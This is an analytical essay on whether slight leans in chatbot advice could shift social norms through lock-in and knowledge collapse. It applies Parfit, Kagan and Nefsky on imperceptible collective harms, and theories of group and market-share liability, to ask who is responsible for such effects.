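Lock-in may be avoidable even for a chatbot with a billion users, because the weights can change as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member less in a larger group. If the AI divides its attention evenly, so that *a* is 1/(N − 1), the condition for lock-in becomes *c* > 1 whatever the number of users, which means people would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Some probably do on questions of medicine or tax law, and perhaps fewer do on whether to move away from a partner.

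The people in this model never talk to each other, and the AI knows only what they tell it. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human beliefs, among the forces that could prevent lock-in. These may protect norms less, because no measurement settles how much a couple should sacrifice for a career. But without a true answer, we also can't call a locked-in norm a false belief. As in the model, though, an early accidental lean could become permanent.

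They also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, which held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", run on the same model, that summarized what they all believed. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. On whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. This is weak evidence about human groups, because copies of one small model may well agree with each other more readily than people do.

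The third part of the study used real conversations from WildChat, with 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' own messages were, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. The trend in this diversity turned downward after each of three dates when the site switched to a new model version. But over the whole period, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

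Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract more requests for them. A narrower range of topics also doesn't imply a narrower range of opinions, since two people can ask about the same moral question and disagree completely.

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) modelled how easy access to AI answers could make a society forget uncommon ideas. Knowledge in this model is a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the ends. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn from the full distribution, to learn more easily from an AI that offers only the middle, or not to learn at all. What they learn becomes public knowledge, and they are rewarded for bringing it closer to the truth. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives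 and assumes that the previous one knew everything there is to know.

Peterson measured the error in public knowledge with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 with no discount on AI, 0.22 with a 20% discount, and 0.40 with a 50% discount. Peterson describes the discounted results as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth than the result with no discount, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

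The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40% of the true distribution. When Peterson let it cover ideas up to 2 standard deviations away, the effect was minimal. The second is that new generations replace old ones. Without them, rare ideas became scarcer, but the loss did not keep getting worse. For the couples, a rare idea might be living apart for two years and then choosing a city together. If chatbots seldom mention it, fewer couples try it, but it is in danger of disappearing only if younger couples never hear of it from anyone else.

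In a newer model, from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people add to general knowledge as a by-product of working things out for themselves. AI advice that suits their situation gives them less reason to make the effort. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative explains that modestly accurate AI can be a net benefit in this model, while very accurate AI can push general knowledge below a critical level, after which it keeps falling. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the risk seriously but objects that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which the first paper does not measure.

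Outputs can also return to chatbots without retraining, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article around its list. A chatbot that later finds the article will treat it as an outside source. Software that detects AI-written text would not help, because a person wrote every word. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results cause a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

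### What holds change back

How much repeated small pushes add up depends on how they fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, around 40% of the effect of one conversation remained after a month. Suppose a model gives its users a push of one unit every month, and 40% of the accumulated total remains each following month. The total goes from 1 to 1.4 to 1.56 and levels off at about 1.67, so ten years of use would have hardly more effect than four months. If instead 40% of each push is permanent, the total after ten years is about 48 units, although people would surely get used to the same arguments long before then. A single follow-up after one month can't distinguish between these possibilities.

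Other influences can also reverse a model's effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections undid the increase. Arguments for a conspiracy theory also had little effect on the practice social media posts that participants wrote, so people can change their beliefs without passing the change on. The corrections worked because somebody knew which claims were false. If a model's advice slightly favors careers, there may be no false claim to correct, and nobody may have noticed the bias.

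Competition between models might also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) concludes that a more varied set of models reduces the narrowing of ideas. But the leading models often lean the same way, which limits the benefit.

Finally, people may react against sameness. In Peterson's model, knowledge of rare ideas becomes more valuable as others neglect it, so some people put extra effort into finding it. The faster they notice its value, the less public knowledge narrows. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves, copy one another or copy an AI that tracks the population's average. Copying takes little effort, but it did not leave the population better off in the long run unless people returned to learning for themselves whenever the AI's answer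 failed.

This kind of correction works best when failure is obvious. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out when they eat the food, but a couple who moved for a job can't compare their life with the one they would have had by staying. A shared slant in relationship advice is also much harder to notice than overuse of the word "delve".

No study has followed the whole path from a model's bias to a changed norm among people who don't use the model. Real people have overturned a convention in small groups, and real users' messages became less varied on some measures, but amplification through networks and training has appeared only in equations and simulations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could randomly assign people to a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To detect a change in norms, the researchers would also have to ask participants' friends and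 colleagues what they expect of one another. Randomizing whole workplaces or towns would be better than randomizing individuals, because a norm could spread from people with the altered chatbot to the comparison group and hide the effect.

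## Whether harms too small to notice can add up to a wrong

Suppose a model's slight lean toward careers weakens the old norm about partners and jobs, and this leaves people worse off. Each conversation changed so little that nobody could identify one that did the damage. It may seem that there was a bad outcome but no wrong. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, calls this the problem of collective harm. Many people together cause something that matters morally, yet each can argue that they have no reason to act otherwise because their own act makes no difference. A driver can make the same argument about climate change, and so can a voter who would rather stay home.

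The best-known answer comes from *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit mainly had consequentialists in mind, who judge actions by how good or bad their outcomes are (Chappell 2021, *Parfit's Ethics*). But the problem affects nearly everyone, because on almost any moral view, hurting people counts against an act.

### The five mistakes

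One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. In one example, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water. It takes four people standing on a platform to work the lift that will save them, and four are ready to do it. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you join, you save no one extra, because the four would have saved the miners without you, and the ten die. Yet counting equal shares would credit you with 20 lives for joining and only ten for going elsewhere.

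Now suppose that only three others are available and that you could save fifty people elsewhere. If you leave, all hundred miners die, even though your share of the rescue would be only 25 lives, fewer than the fifty you could save elsewhere. Parfit concludes that we should compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if they don't. By that test, joining saves nobody in the first case and a hundred people in the second.

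This test has a problem when two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made him worse off, so someone who looks only at the effects of each single act would have to say that neither murderer did anything wrong. Parfit called this the second mistake, and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The responsible group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes an uninvolved bystander, even though the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and the bystander had acted differently.

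It is also a mistake to ignore very small chances when a great deal is at stake. On the estimate Parfit uses, one vote in a large, closely contested American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is

(1 / 100,000,000) × 200,000,000 × average benefit = 2 × average benefit

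From an impartial point of view, voting is therefore worth the trouble if the better president would benefit the average American by more than half as much as voting burdens the voter. Parfit's other example is an engineer who ignores one-in-a-million risks in the parts of a nuclear reactor. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 parts that could cause a catastrophe, and each part had that chance of failing on any given day, we should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

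The remaining two mistakes are to ignore effects because they are very small, and to ignore them because nobody can notice them. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Nobody minds losing two seconds, but together they lose more than half an hour. Effects that nobody can notice are a harder case, because it is not obvious that an unnoticeable harm is a harm at all. Parfit used two imaginary cases to argue that such effects matter.

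### Drops of water and harmless torturers

In the first case, a thousand wounded men lie in a desert, painfully thirsty. A thousand people elsewhere each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. The cart will take the water to the men, who will share it equally. Each pint therefore gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, about half a millilitre.

A man with no water might notice half a millilitre. So suppose that a hundred people have already poured in their pints, and that once a man has a tenth of a pint he can't notice another half millilitre. If unnoticeable effects never give anyone a reason to act, none of the other 900 people has a reason to pour. If they don't pour, the men will go without nine tenths of the water they could have had.

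Someone might object that if a man can't tell the difference, his thirst has not become any less painful. Parfit's reply starts from two assumptions that look plausible. The first is that pain cannot get better or worse by an amount too small to notice. The second is that "at least as bad as" is transitive, meaning that if pain C is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as A, then C is at least as bad as A. On the first assumption, a man's thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, and at least as bad with 102 as with 101. The second assumption links 900 such steps, which together imply that a full pint relieves his thirst no more than a tenth of a pint would. That is absurd, so one of the assumptions must be false.

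Parfit rejected the assumption that a pain cannot get worse unless the person notices. On his view, a pain is bad because of how much the person minds it, and people can be slightly wrong about how much they mind something. Anyone who keeps the assumption has to accept that many steps can together make a pain much worse even though no single step makes it worse. On either view, Parfit thought, an act could be wrong because of effects that no one notices.

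The second case involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In what Parfit calls the bad old days, each torturer had one victim and turned that victim's switch a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand victims' machines. Each victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. If that excused them, the torturers could have become innocent just by spreading their turns across all the victims.

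In 1984, Parfit offered two explanations of what the torturers do wrong. One is that each torturer causes tiny increases in pain that add up across a thousand victims. The other is that each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit preferred the first but thought the second would be less controversial.

### What Parfit withdrew

Parfit soon retracted part of this, the 1984 chapter's principle that each person should pour in their pint if enough others would do so and if the men would benefit most when everyone did. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, describes the objection that led him to retract it, which came from the philosopher Bart Gruzalski. If one pint more or less makes no difference, the men benefit just as much from 999 pints as from 1,000, so they don't benefit most when everyone pours.

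Parfit's earlier chapter had accused other people of ignoring the effects of what we do together. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine", because we never need to appeal to those effects. He argued that the effects of single acts are enough, provided that we judge people by what they had reason to expect.

The draft illustrates this proviso with miners who are all in one of two flooding shafts, A or B, with equal probability. Closing the first gate saves ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two saves five people on average, so we should close the third, even though closing one of the others would certainly save more. Similarly, a gunman who doesn't know that someone else is about to shoot the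 same victim acts wrongly because he has every reason to expect that his shot will kill. If the two gunmen planned the killing together, each acted wrongly when he agreed to it, because his agreement made it likely that the other would shoot. Neither judgment depends on what the two did as a group.

The effect of a single act can depend on how many other people act. Let H(*n*) be the total effect when *n* people act. The last person to join adds H(*n*) − H(*n* − 1), while an equal share of the total is H(*n*)/*n*. Effects are additive when these two numbers are always equal, as they are while the water cart has room and each pint poured adds a pint. But if the cart holds only 1,000 pints and 1,001 people each pour one, an equal share is still almost a pint, while adding or removing one person changes nothing. The total effect is then overdetermined, because it would have happened without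 any one of them. Between these extremes, each further act may add something, but less than the one before.

Someone who arrives at a full cart has no reason to pour, but a torturer whose machine still adds to the current is in a different position. Parfit illustrates this with a story about a torturer's nephew, who visits on a day when nobody else is at work and is invited by his uncle to press the button. The machines are already half primed, as if 500 torturers had pressed their buttons, and the uncle says lightning did it. Pressing the button would have exactly the same effect on the victims if the uncle were lying and 500 colleagues had been in that morning. Parfit could not see how the cause of the priming could change whether the nephew should press the button. If it doesn't, the wrong can't lie in belonging to a group, since the nephew may be acting alone.

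Parfit added that explanations based on groups still rely on single acts. To say who belongs to the group that relieves the men's thirst, we have to leave out people whose water only overflowed, so we have to ask what each person's act did. Parfit only sketched this part of the argument, and not everyone shares the intuition about the nephew. Spiekermann thinks that if 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons and nothing can change that, the last one does no wrong by pressing too, because the others have no choices left that could combine with that press to cause noticeable pain.

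In the draft, Parfit still found thinking about groups useful in practice. A driver in Los Angeles who doesn't repair a faulty exhaust does a trivial amount of harm to each of a great many people, and sympathy for any one of them is unlikely to change the driver's mind. It may help to remember that such drivers together damage people's lungs. Parfit thought it better still to imagine all the pollution from one's own car falling on one person. The total harm would be the same, and few people would think it acceptable to impose it to save the cost of a repair. But Parfit allowed that people who spread harm thinly may deserve less blame, because hurting one person badly usually takes more brutality.

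### Risk instead of pain

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that unnoticed effects on large numbers of people matter but criticizes Parfit's reasons. Parfit's examples stipulate that the acts together cause the harm and that everybody knows it, but in practice it can be very hard to show that the other acts took place. For example, about 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. The government held that one exposure would not have caused their illnesses and that the many other exposures needed to cause them had not occurred. When Shrader-Frechette wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men.

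Shrader-Frechette also thinks that pain is the wrong model for harm, because a chemical can damage someone's cells without hurting. The alternative is to count an increase in risk as a harm in itself. On the estimate Shrader-Frechette cites, one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers. If 5,000 people each receive one rad, we should expect one extra cancer, even though none of them felt anything and no doctor could tell which cancer the radiation caused. Counting risk this way makes the effect of each exposure measurable without assuming pains too small to feel.

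This is closer to Parfit's view than Shrader-Frechette's criticism suggests, since his warning against ignoring small chances already covers radiation. But Parfit treated small chances and unnoticeable effects as separate problems, and many real cases that seem to involve unnoticeable effects may actually involve small chances.

### Kagan's chickens

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that all of them do. Kagan's main example is a shopper who wonders whether to buy a chicken from a factory farm. The butcher doesn't order a new bird for every one sold, but orders a crate of 25 whenever 25 have gone. If each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and an order means that 25 more chickens suffer, the expected effect of one purchase is

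(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

which is the same as if the butcher had replaced each bird individually.

Kagan points out that either every customer makes a difference or none does, depending on the day's total, so the 25th customer has no special role. If exactly 75 people buy chickens, the butcher orders three crates, and would have ordered only two if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and one customer fewer would not have changed the order. Since a shopper can't know the total in advance, the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken. But a shopper who knew that there would be 66 other customers could buy a chicken without adding to the suffering.

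The torturers seem not to fit this pattern, because no single turn of the switch triggers anything. Parfit would say that each turn makes the pain slightly worse without the victim noticing. Kagan finds this hard to believe, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. If 777 turns and 778 turns feel the same, the last turn adds current and perhaps makes the nerves fire faster, but it adds no pain.

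Kagan concludes instead that such a case is impossible. If we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" after every turn, the answer is no at zero and yes at a thousand, so it must change at some point. The change may be slight. For example, the victim may report mild discomfort 11 times in a hundred instead of ten. But if the victim is simply reporting how things feel, some turns must change how the victim feels. A torturer can't know which ones, so each turn risks causing more pain.

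### Nefsky's reply, and helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same year. As Spiekermann presents the reply, the victim could truthfully say after one turn, "This feels just like the last step, but it does hurt now." So a change in the answer to "Are you in pain?" does not show that neighbouring steps feel different. Colours seem to work similarly. A strip can fade from green to orange so gradually that nobody can tell neighbouring patches apart, although everyone sees that the ends differ. If "feels the same as" is not transitive, a thousand steps that each feel the same as the one before can end in agony.

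Kagan anticipated something like this, and argued that two steps can feel different even if the victim can tell them apart only by comparing each with a third, such as no current at all. The dispute is then about what it means for two experiences to feel the same, a question that may have no clear answer. But if Nefsky is right, in some cases a single act has no chance of making anyone feel worse, and an argument from expected effects can't show that it is wrong.

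Nefsky doesn't think it is enough to point to the group instead. A torturer can reply, "My press made no difference, so why count me among the people who caused the pain?" The philosopher Christopher Kutz has an answer for people who knowingly take part in a joint project, such as a picnic. If one friend puts the blanket on a flower bed, the others share some responsibility for the damage. But Nefsky points out that this kind of responsibility doesn't show that the others did anything they ought not to have done. Drivers who contribute to climate change don't have a joint project, and neither do people who ask the same chatbot about a job offer.

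Nefsky says the missing element is a way for the act to play a real part in bringing about the outcome. In a separate paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can do this even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Pouring a pint can help the wounded men as long as they might still go on suffering at least partly because too few people pour. Once the cart is full, that is no longer possible, and another pint is superfluous.

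This account gives the intuitive answer about the water without relying on relief too small to notice. But "helping" now has to mean something other than improving the result, and a strict consequentialist may ask why that should matter. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, makes a related distinction that may help. An act can be among the causes of a death without changing whether the death occurs, as each bullet is when two gunmen fire at once. Petersson suggests that this causal role could make the act wrong. If so, the act's own effects can count against it even when they change nothing overall. Frank Jackson, by contrast, holds that consequentialists should accept that a gunman who is certain to make no difference does no wrong.

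### What kind of effect a change of norm is

Much of this dispute does not matter for the million couples, because Parfit, Shrader-Frechette and Kagan would all count the half-point push in much the same way. The push changes the decision of about one couple in fifty, and that couple moves to another city. Each conversation therefore has a small chance of a large effect. The effects roughly add up, because each further conversation adds about a fiftieth of a changed decision, however many others there have been.

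The effects on people who don't use the model are harder to classify. Each small push affects a different couple, whereas the torturers' tiny effects all fall on the same victims. The nurse who turns down a promotion is more like one of those victims, because the changed decisions of many other people all affect her. One more colleague who moves for a job makes her refusal look slightly odder. The effect is additive if each such colleague adds about the same amount, and diminishing if the fiftieth adds less than the fifth. But if people act only once enough others have, as in Granovetter's account of thresholds, most changed decisions will have no effect on the norm and a few will have a large one.

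We can't simply copy Kagan's calculation in that last case. It works because a butcher sets the size of an order in proportion to the number of sales that triggers it, but the size of a norm's collapse need not be proportional to the number of people needed to cause it. Suppose the old norm collapses once 250,000 couples have moved, and the collapse affects a million people. If we think any total from 200,000 to 300,000 couples is equally likely, one more move has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive, so it changes the norm for an expected ten people. Since only one conversation in fifty causes a move, one conversation changes the norm for an expected 0.2 people.

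If we were sure that only 100,000 couples would move, the expected effect of one conversation would be zero, because the norm would survive anyway. It would also be zero if we were sure that 400,000 would move, perhaps because of rising housing costs or a popular television series, because the norm would then collapse without that conversation. Nefsky's account has similar implications, since one conversation can help bring about the change only while it is still open whether enough couples will move.

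In large populations, the effects are probably closer to additive than this sharp threshold suggests. If people follow their thresholds only loosely, as in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, a small push on everyone has a small but fairly predictable effect. But nobody has measured which description fits a real norm, and a norm may respond additively for years before it reaches a tipping point. The same calculation gives a very different result for a developer, because one choice in training affects all the conversations at once.

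Kagan's doubt about whether pain can be unnoticeable has little force when applied to changes of opinion, because an opinion isn't bad on account of how it feels. A person can easily become slightly more inclined to take a job without noticing, and a good enough survey could detect the change across a large group.

It is much harder to show that these small effects are harms. Each turn of the torturers' switch moves the victim toward more pain, so the turns add up to suffering. Of the 20,000 couples who took the job because of the push, some will be glad they went and others will regret it. The nurse may find it harder to stay, while a colleague whose family always expected her to put her husband's career first may find it easier to leave. Parfit's arithmetic gives us a reason to count all of these effects, however small or thinly spread, but we can't use it to decide whether each one is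 a loss or a gain. Without a separate account of what makes a change in a norm bad, we can't say whether the total is a harm.

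## Who is responsible for the total effect

If a slight lean toward careers does leave people worse off, the total effect results from the developer's choice of how the model will answer everyone who asks about a job offer. Each user chooses only one conversation, so the puzzle about contributions too small to matter applies mostly to users.

### One choice that governs a million conversations

In the example of the million couples, the push changes about 20,000 decisions, and chance would rarely move that total by more than a few hundred. A developer that knew the size of the push could therefore predict the total almost exactly.

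Whether a small act looks harmful can depend on what we count as one act. Spiekermann contrasts a short pleasure drive, whose emissions may be too small to register as harm, with everything a person emits. Spiekermann cites John Broome's estimate that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country wipe out more than six months of healthy human life. Säde Hormio also recommends judging patterns of behaviour over time instead of isolated acts (in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman, 2024).

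A driver reaches a total like that only after years of repeating the drive, but a developer reaches its total with one release. In Parfit's terms, the developer is closer to the torturer who turns a victim's switch a thousand times than to one of a thousand torturers who each turn it once.

This holds even if the lean came from the training text and nobody at the company chose it, because someone decided to release that version. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a paper on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, treats an agent's default attitude to risk as a choice that developers make, sometimes against what users would prefer. A default in career advice is a similar choice, even if developers leave it as training produced it.

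The argument makes the developer answerable only for what its own model adds, and not for the effects of housing costs or television.

### Excuses a developer could offer

A developer might say that it neither intended the effect nor could have foreseen it. Lack of intention reduces blame, but people still answer for accidents they should have prevented. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) argues that ignorance excuses someone only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. Similarly, *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) says an agent is responsible only if it had the relevant information or "reasonable access" to it.

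When ChatGPT came out in 2022, hardly anyone could have predicted that the word "delve" would become more common. But Jeripity Venkata has since measured an individualist lean in three companies' models using only 840 answers. A developer could easily run such a test on every new version, so it can no longer plausibly claim not to know about the lean.

The developer's ignorance of how the lean affects norms is more excusable, because nobody else knows either. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why gradual effects are hard to attribute. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the isolation, the isolation may be leading them to use the chatbot, or both. But the excuse gets weaker each year that the developer could investigate and doesn't.

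The developer might also point out that users asked for the advice and can ignore it. A couple who consider the model's suggestion and then move have indeed made their own decision. But no couple decided that 20,000 extra couples should move, and people can hardly reject an influence they can't detect. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, suggests that chatbots also make their influence harder to reject by gradually changing the language people use to work out what they want. If a model habitually calls moving "growth" and staying "sacrifice", a user might reject its advice and still think about the decision in the model's terms. Monti argues this philosophically and does not measure how often it happens.

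The users' invitation does not cover the nurse. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) makes the same point about consent to the use of personal data.

The remaining excuse is that rival models would have had the same effect anyway. Thompson points out that if this excuse works for one contributor, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it in the absence of any other sufficient act. By that test, both of Parfit's gunmen cause their victim's death.

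For changed decisions, a company usually can't excuse its push by saying that its rivals would produce the same total without it. Suppose three companies each advise a third of the couples, all with the same half-point push. If one company removes its push, about 6,700 of the 20,000 changed decisions no longer happen, even if the other two keep theirs. Its rivals could make up the difference only if its users switched to them, and few people will switch over a half-point difference they can't detect.

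The excuse is stronger when a norm has a tipping point, because the other two companies might push it past that point by themselves. But Spiekermann excused the last torturer only because the others' choices were already fixed, and rival companies can each still change their defaults in the next version.

Competition may still limit what a company can do. Thompson notes that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose the options they had. For example, American regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have required more spending on safety. Similarly, competition might force a developer to release a model by the spring, but the developer could still test the model's advice first.

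### Inside the company

A developer is also made up of many people. If an assistant's advice slightly favours personal advancement by default, one employee may have chosen sample conversations that made the assistant more useful, another may have told raters to reward decisive answers, and a designer may have put the verdict before the reasons. Each of these decisions is sensible, and none of the people making them could have predicted the resulting bias. Thompson (1980) described the same difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

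Part of Thompson's answer is to describe the outcome more precisely. A particular manager may well be responsible for releasing the model without checking which way its advice leaned, even though probably no employee is responsible for changing what a society expects of couples. Thompson accepts that this approach has limits, because an organization can do more harm than we could fairly blame on all its members together.

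Thompson therefore proposes giving named people the job of monitoring the organization and correcting its faults, so that we know whom to blame if they neglect it. A developer would put someone in charge of finding and correcting any slant in its model's advice, and a business that builds a product on the model would do the same for its own instructions to the model. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know most about how a model was trained are likely to be employees whose pay depends on its success.

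Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company itself can be responsible. List's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. On their account, a group can be responsible if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls its choices. A well-organized company can meet these conditions even if none of its employees did anything very wrong.

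A crowd can't meet List's conditions for responsibility as a group. He imagines an unforeseeable stampede in a town centre for which nobody is responsible, neither the pedestrians as a group nor the police. A chatbot's users resemble that crowd, so on this account they have no collective responsibility. The developer is a group agent, so it is responsible as a company for the model's default behaviour. A careers service that offers the model under its own name is also a group agent, and it is responsible for whatever it can test and control, such as the system prompt.

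List also cautions that wanting someone to hold responsible does not prove that a responsible party exists. Thompson worries about holding only the company responsible, because any penalty we impose on it will fall on individuals, including some who did nothing wrong.

In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz argues that people who take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does. A central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Each airman made almost no difference to the firestorm, but Kutz holds each of them accountable for it. The developer's employees also have a joint project, so the designer can't dismiss the lean as the training team's business. The comparison is imperfect because destruction was the purpose of the raid, while the lean is a by-product. Accountability for a by-product might mean no more than acknowledging the problem and helping to fix it.

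### Businesses that deploy the model, and users

Kutz's account also extends to the careers service, which knowingly joins the developer in giving people advice, but not to users.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe fiduciary duties to people who come to rely on an assistant over time. A fiduciary must use their power over another person's affairs in that person's interest, as a trustee must. If different companies control a model's training and its monitoring, each owes the duties that come with the part it controls. A careers service that instructed the model to encourage ambition would therefore have to justify that instruction to its clients. But the duties Lange describes protect only users, so the nurse has no claim under them.

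Joel Feinberg's idea of accumulative harm, from *Harm to Others* (1984), does cover people like the nurse. In the standard case, air pollution, the exhaust from one car harms nobody, but the exhaust from all of them passes a threshold and makes people ill. Since no driver does wrong just by driving, a public authority has to limit the total and divide the permitted amount among drivers. Drivers then do wrong if they exceed their share.

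A couple who ask about a job offer are like the driver, and perhaps a small careers service is too. Under Feinberg's approach, they need do nothing until an authority sets rules. The largest developers may be different, because one company's default could be enough to cross the threshold, in which case its act was not harmless even by itself. If it takes several developers to cross the threshold, each would have to keep within an allowance. It is hard to see how an authority would set that allowance, because there is no unit for measuring a lean in advice as there is for carbon.

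The account in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) gives users more responsibility. Young's main example is clothing made in sweatshops. In legal and moral reasoning, people usually look for those whose actions caused a harm and blame them alone. That works for a manager who has workers beaten, but it misses much of what keeps sweatshops going. The retailer J.C. Penney, for instance, had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. On Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes to a process that produces injustice shares responsibility for changing it, even if they are not to blame.

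Young draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that people who can do more have greater obligations. By that standard, the developer should do the most about the default. The careers service could refuse to license a model unless its developer measures the lean, much as Milwaukee's council voted in 2003 to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met labour standards. Users could press for such rules together. Philosophers disagree about whether an unorganized group such as consumers can have a duty at all. In a paper in Campbell and Torpman's collection, Vuko Andrić discusses one proposal, that the individual members have a duty to form a group that can act.

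Young's model applies only where there is injustice, which Young defines as large categories of people being under a systematic threat of domination or of losing the means to develop their capacities. Slightly stronger pressure to accept promotions may not be serious enough to count. Young also observes that in the blame model, harm is a departure from an acceptable normal state. The old norm about partners and jobs was not obviously acceptable, since it may have kept many women from taking promotions.

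### Several developers with similar models

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California had to decide what to do when many companies sell the same harmful product. Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and years later Sindell could not prove which of them had made her mother's pills.

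The court ruled that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market, each could be liable for a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. This rule, known as market-share liability, is roughly fair over many cases. A company that sold 30% of the drug probably caused about 300 of every 1,000 injuries. If it pays 30% of the damages in all 1,000 cases, it pays about as much as it would by compensating those 300 people in full.

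Chatbots present nearly the reverse difficulty, because a couple usually know which model they consulted but can't show that it changed their decision. In the example, about 520,000 couples take the job, some 20,000 of them because of the push. The chance that the push was decisive for any particular couple who moved is therefore under 4%, whereas civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not. Sindell also had a diagnosed illness, while many of the 20,000 couples may be glad they went, and the nurse has suffered nothing that a court could easily value in money.

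Market share would also be a poor measure of each developer's contribution, because some models are more biased than others. If three companies have equal numbers of users and one company's model is half as biased as each of the other two, that company contributes 20% of the total effect but would pay a third of the damages if they were divided by market share.

*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) recognizes that AI use may substantially harm a group without giving any individual grounds to sue, and suggests that courts could establish harm and assign remedies for the group as a whole. Statistics might then show that 20,000 decisions had changed, and no one would have to identify the couples. A court would still need a reason to treat those changes as an injury.

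*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicted that AI companies would invest too little in preventing diffuse social harms, such as reduced trust in online sources, because it is difficult to hold any one company liable for them. Individuals are unlikely to challenge these harms because, as Smuha points out, each person's loss may be too small to be worth challenging. In a passage quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Smuha adds that it is hard to make people feel responsible for a practice that does harm only in combination with what others do.

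### A duty to measure and correct

A company can have a duty to fix something without being to blame for it. A developer that released a model in 2023 with a lean nobody had yet measured may not be to blame for the effects. Now that the developer can measure the lean, it should, and if it refuses for years, it will be to blame for effects it could have caught.

Lange describes this as a duty to know, which a developer can breach even if no user is harmed. A person reading their own conversations one at a time is unlikely to notice a drift over several months, but the developer could see it in data from many users. Lange wants developers to monitor whole populations of users, watch for gradual change as well as sudden failures, and decide in advance how they will respond to problems. If a company says monitoring costs too much, reviewers with no commercial tie to it should be able to inspect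 its figures and publish their findings. Lange acknowledges that developers would have to observe their users more closely and would gain more power over them.

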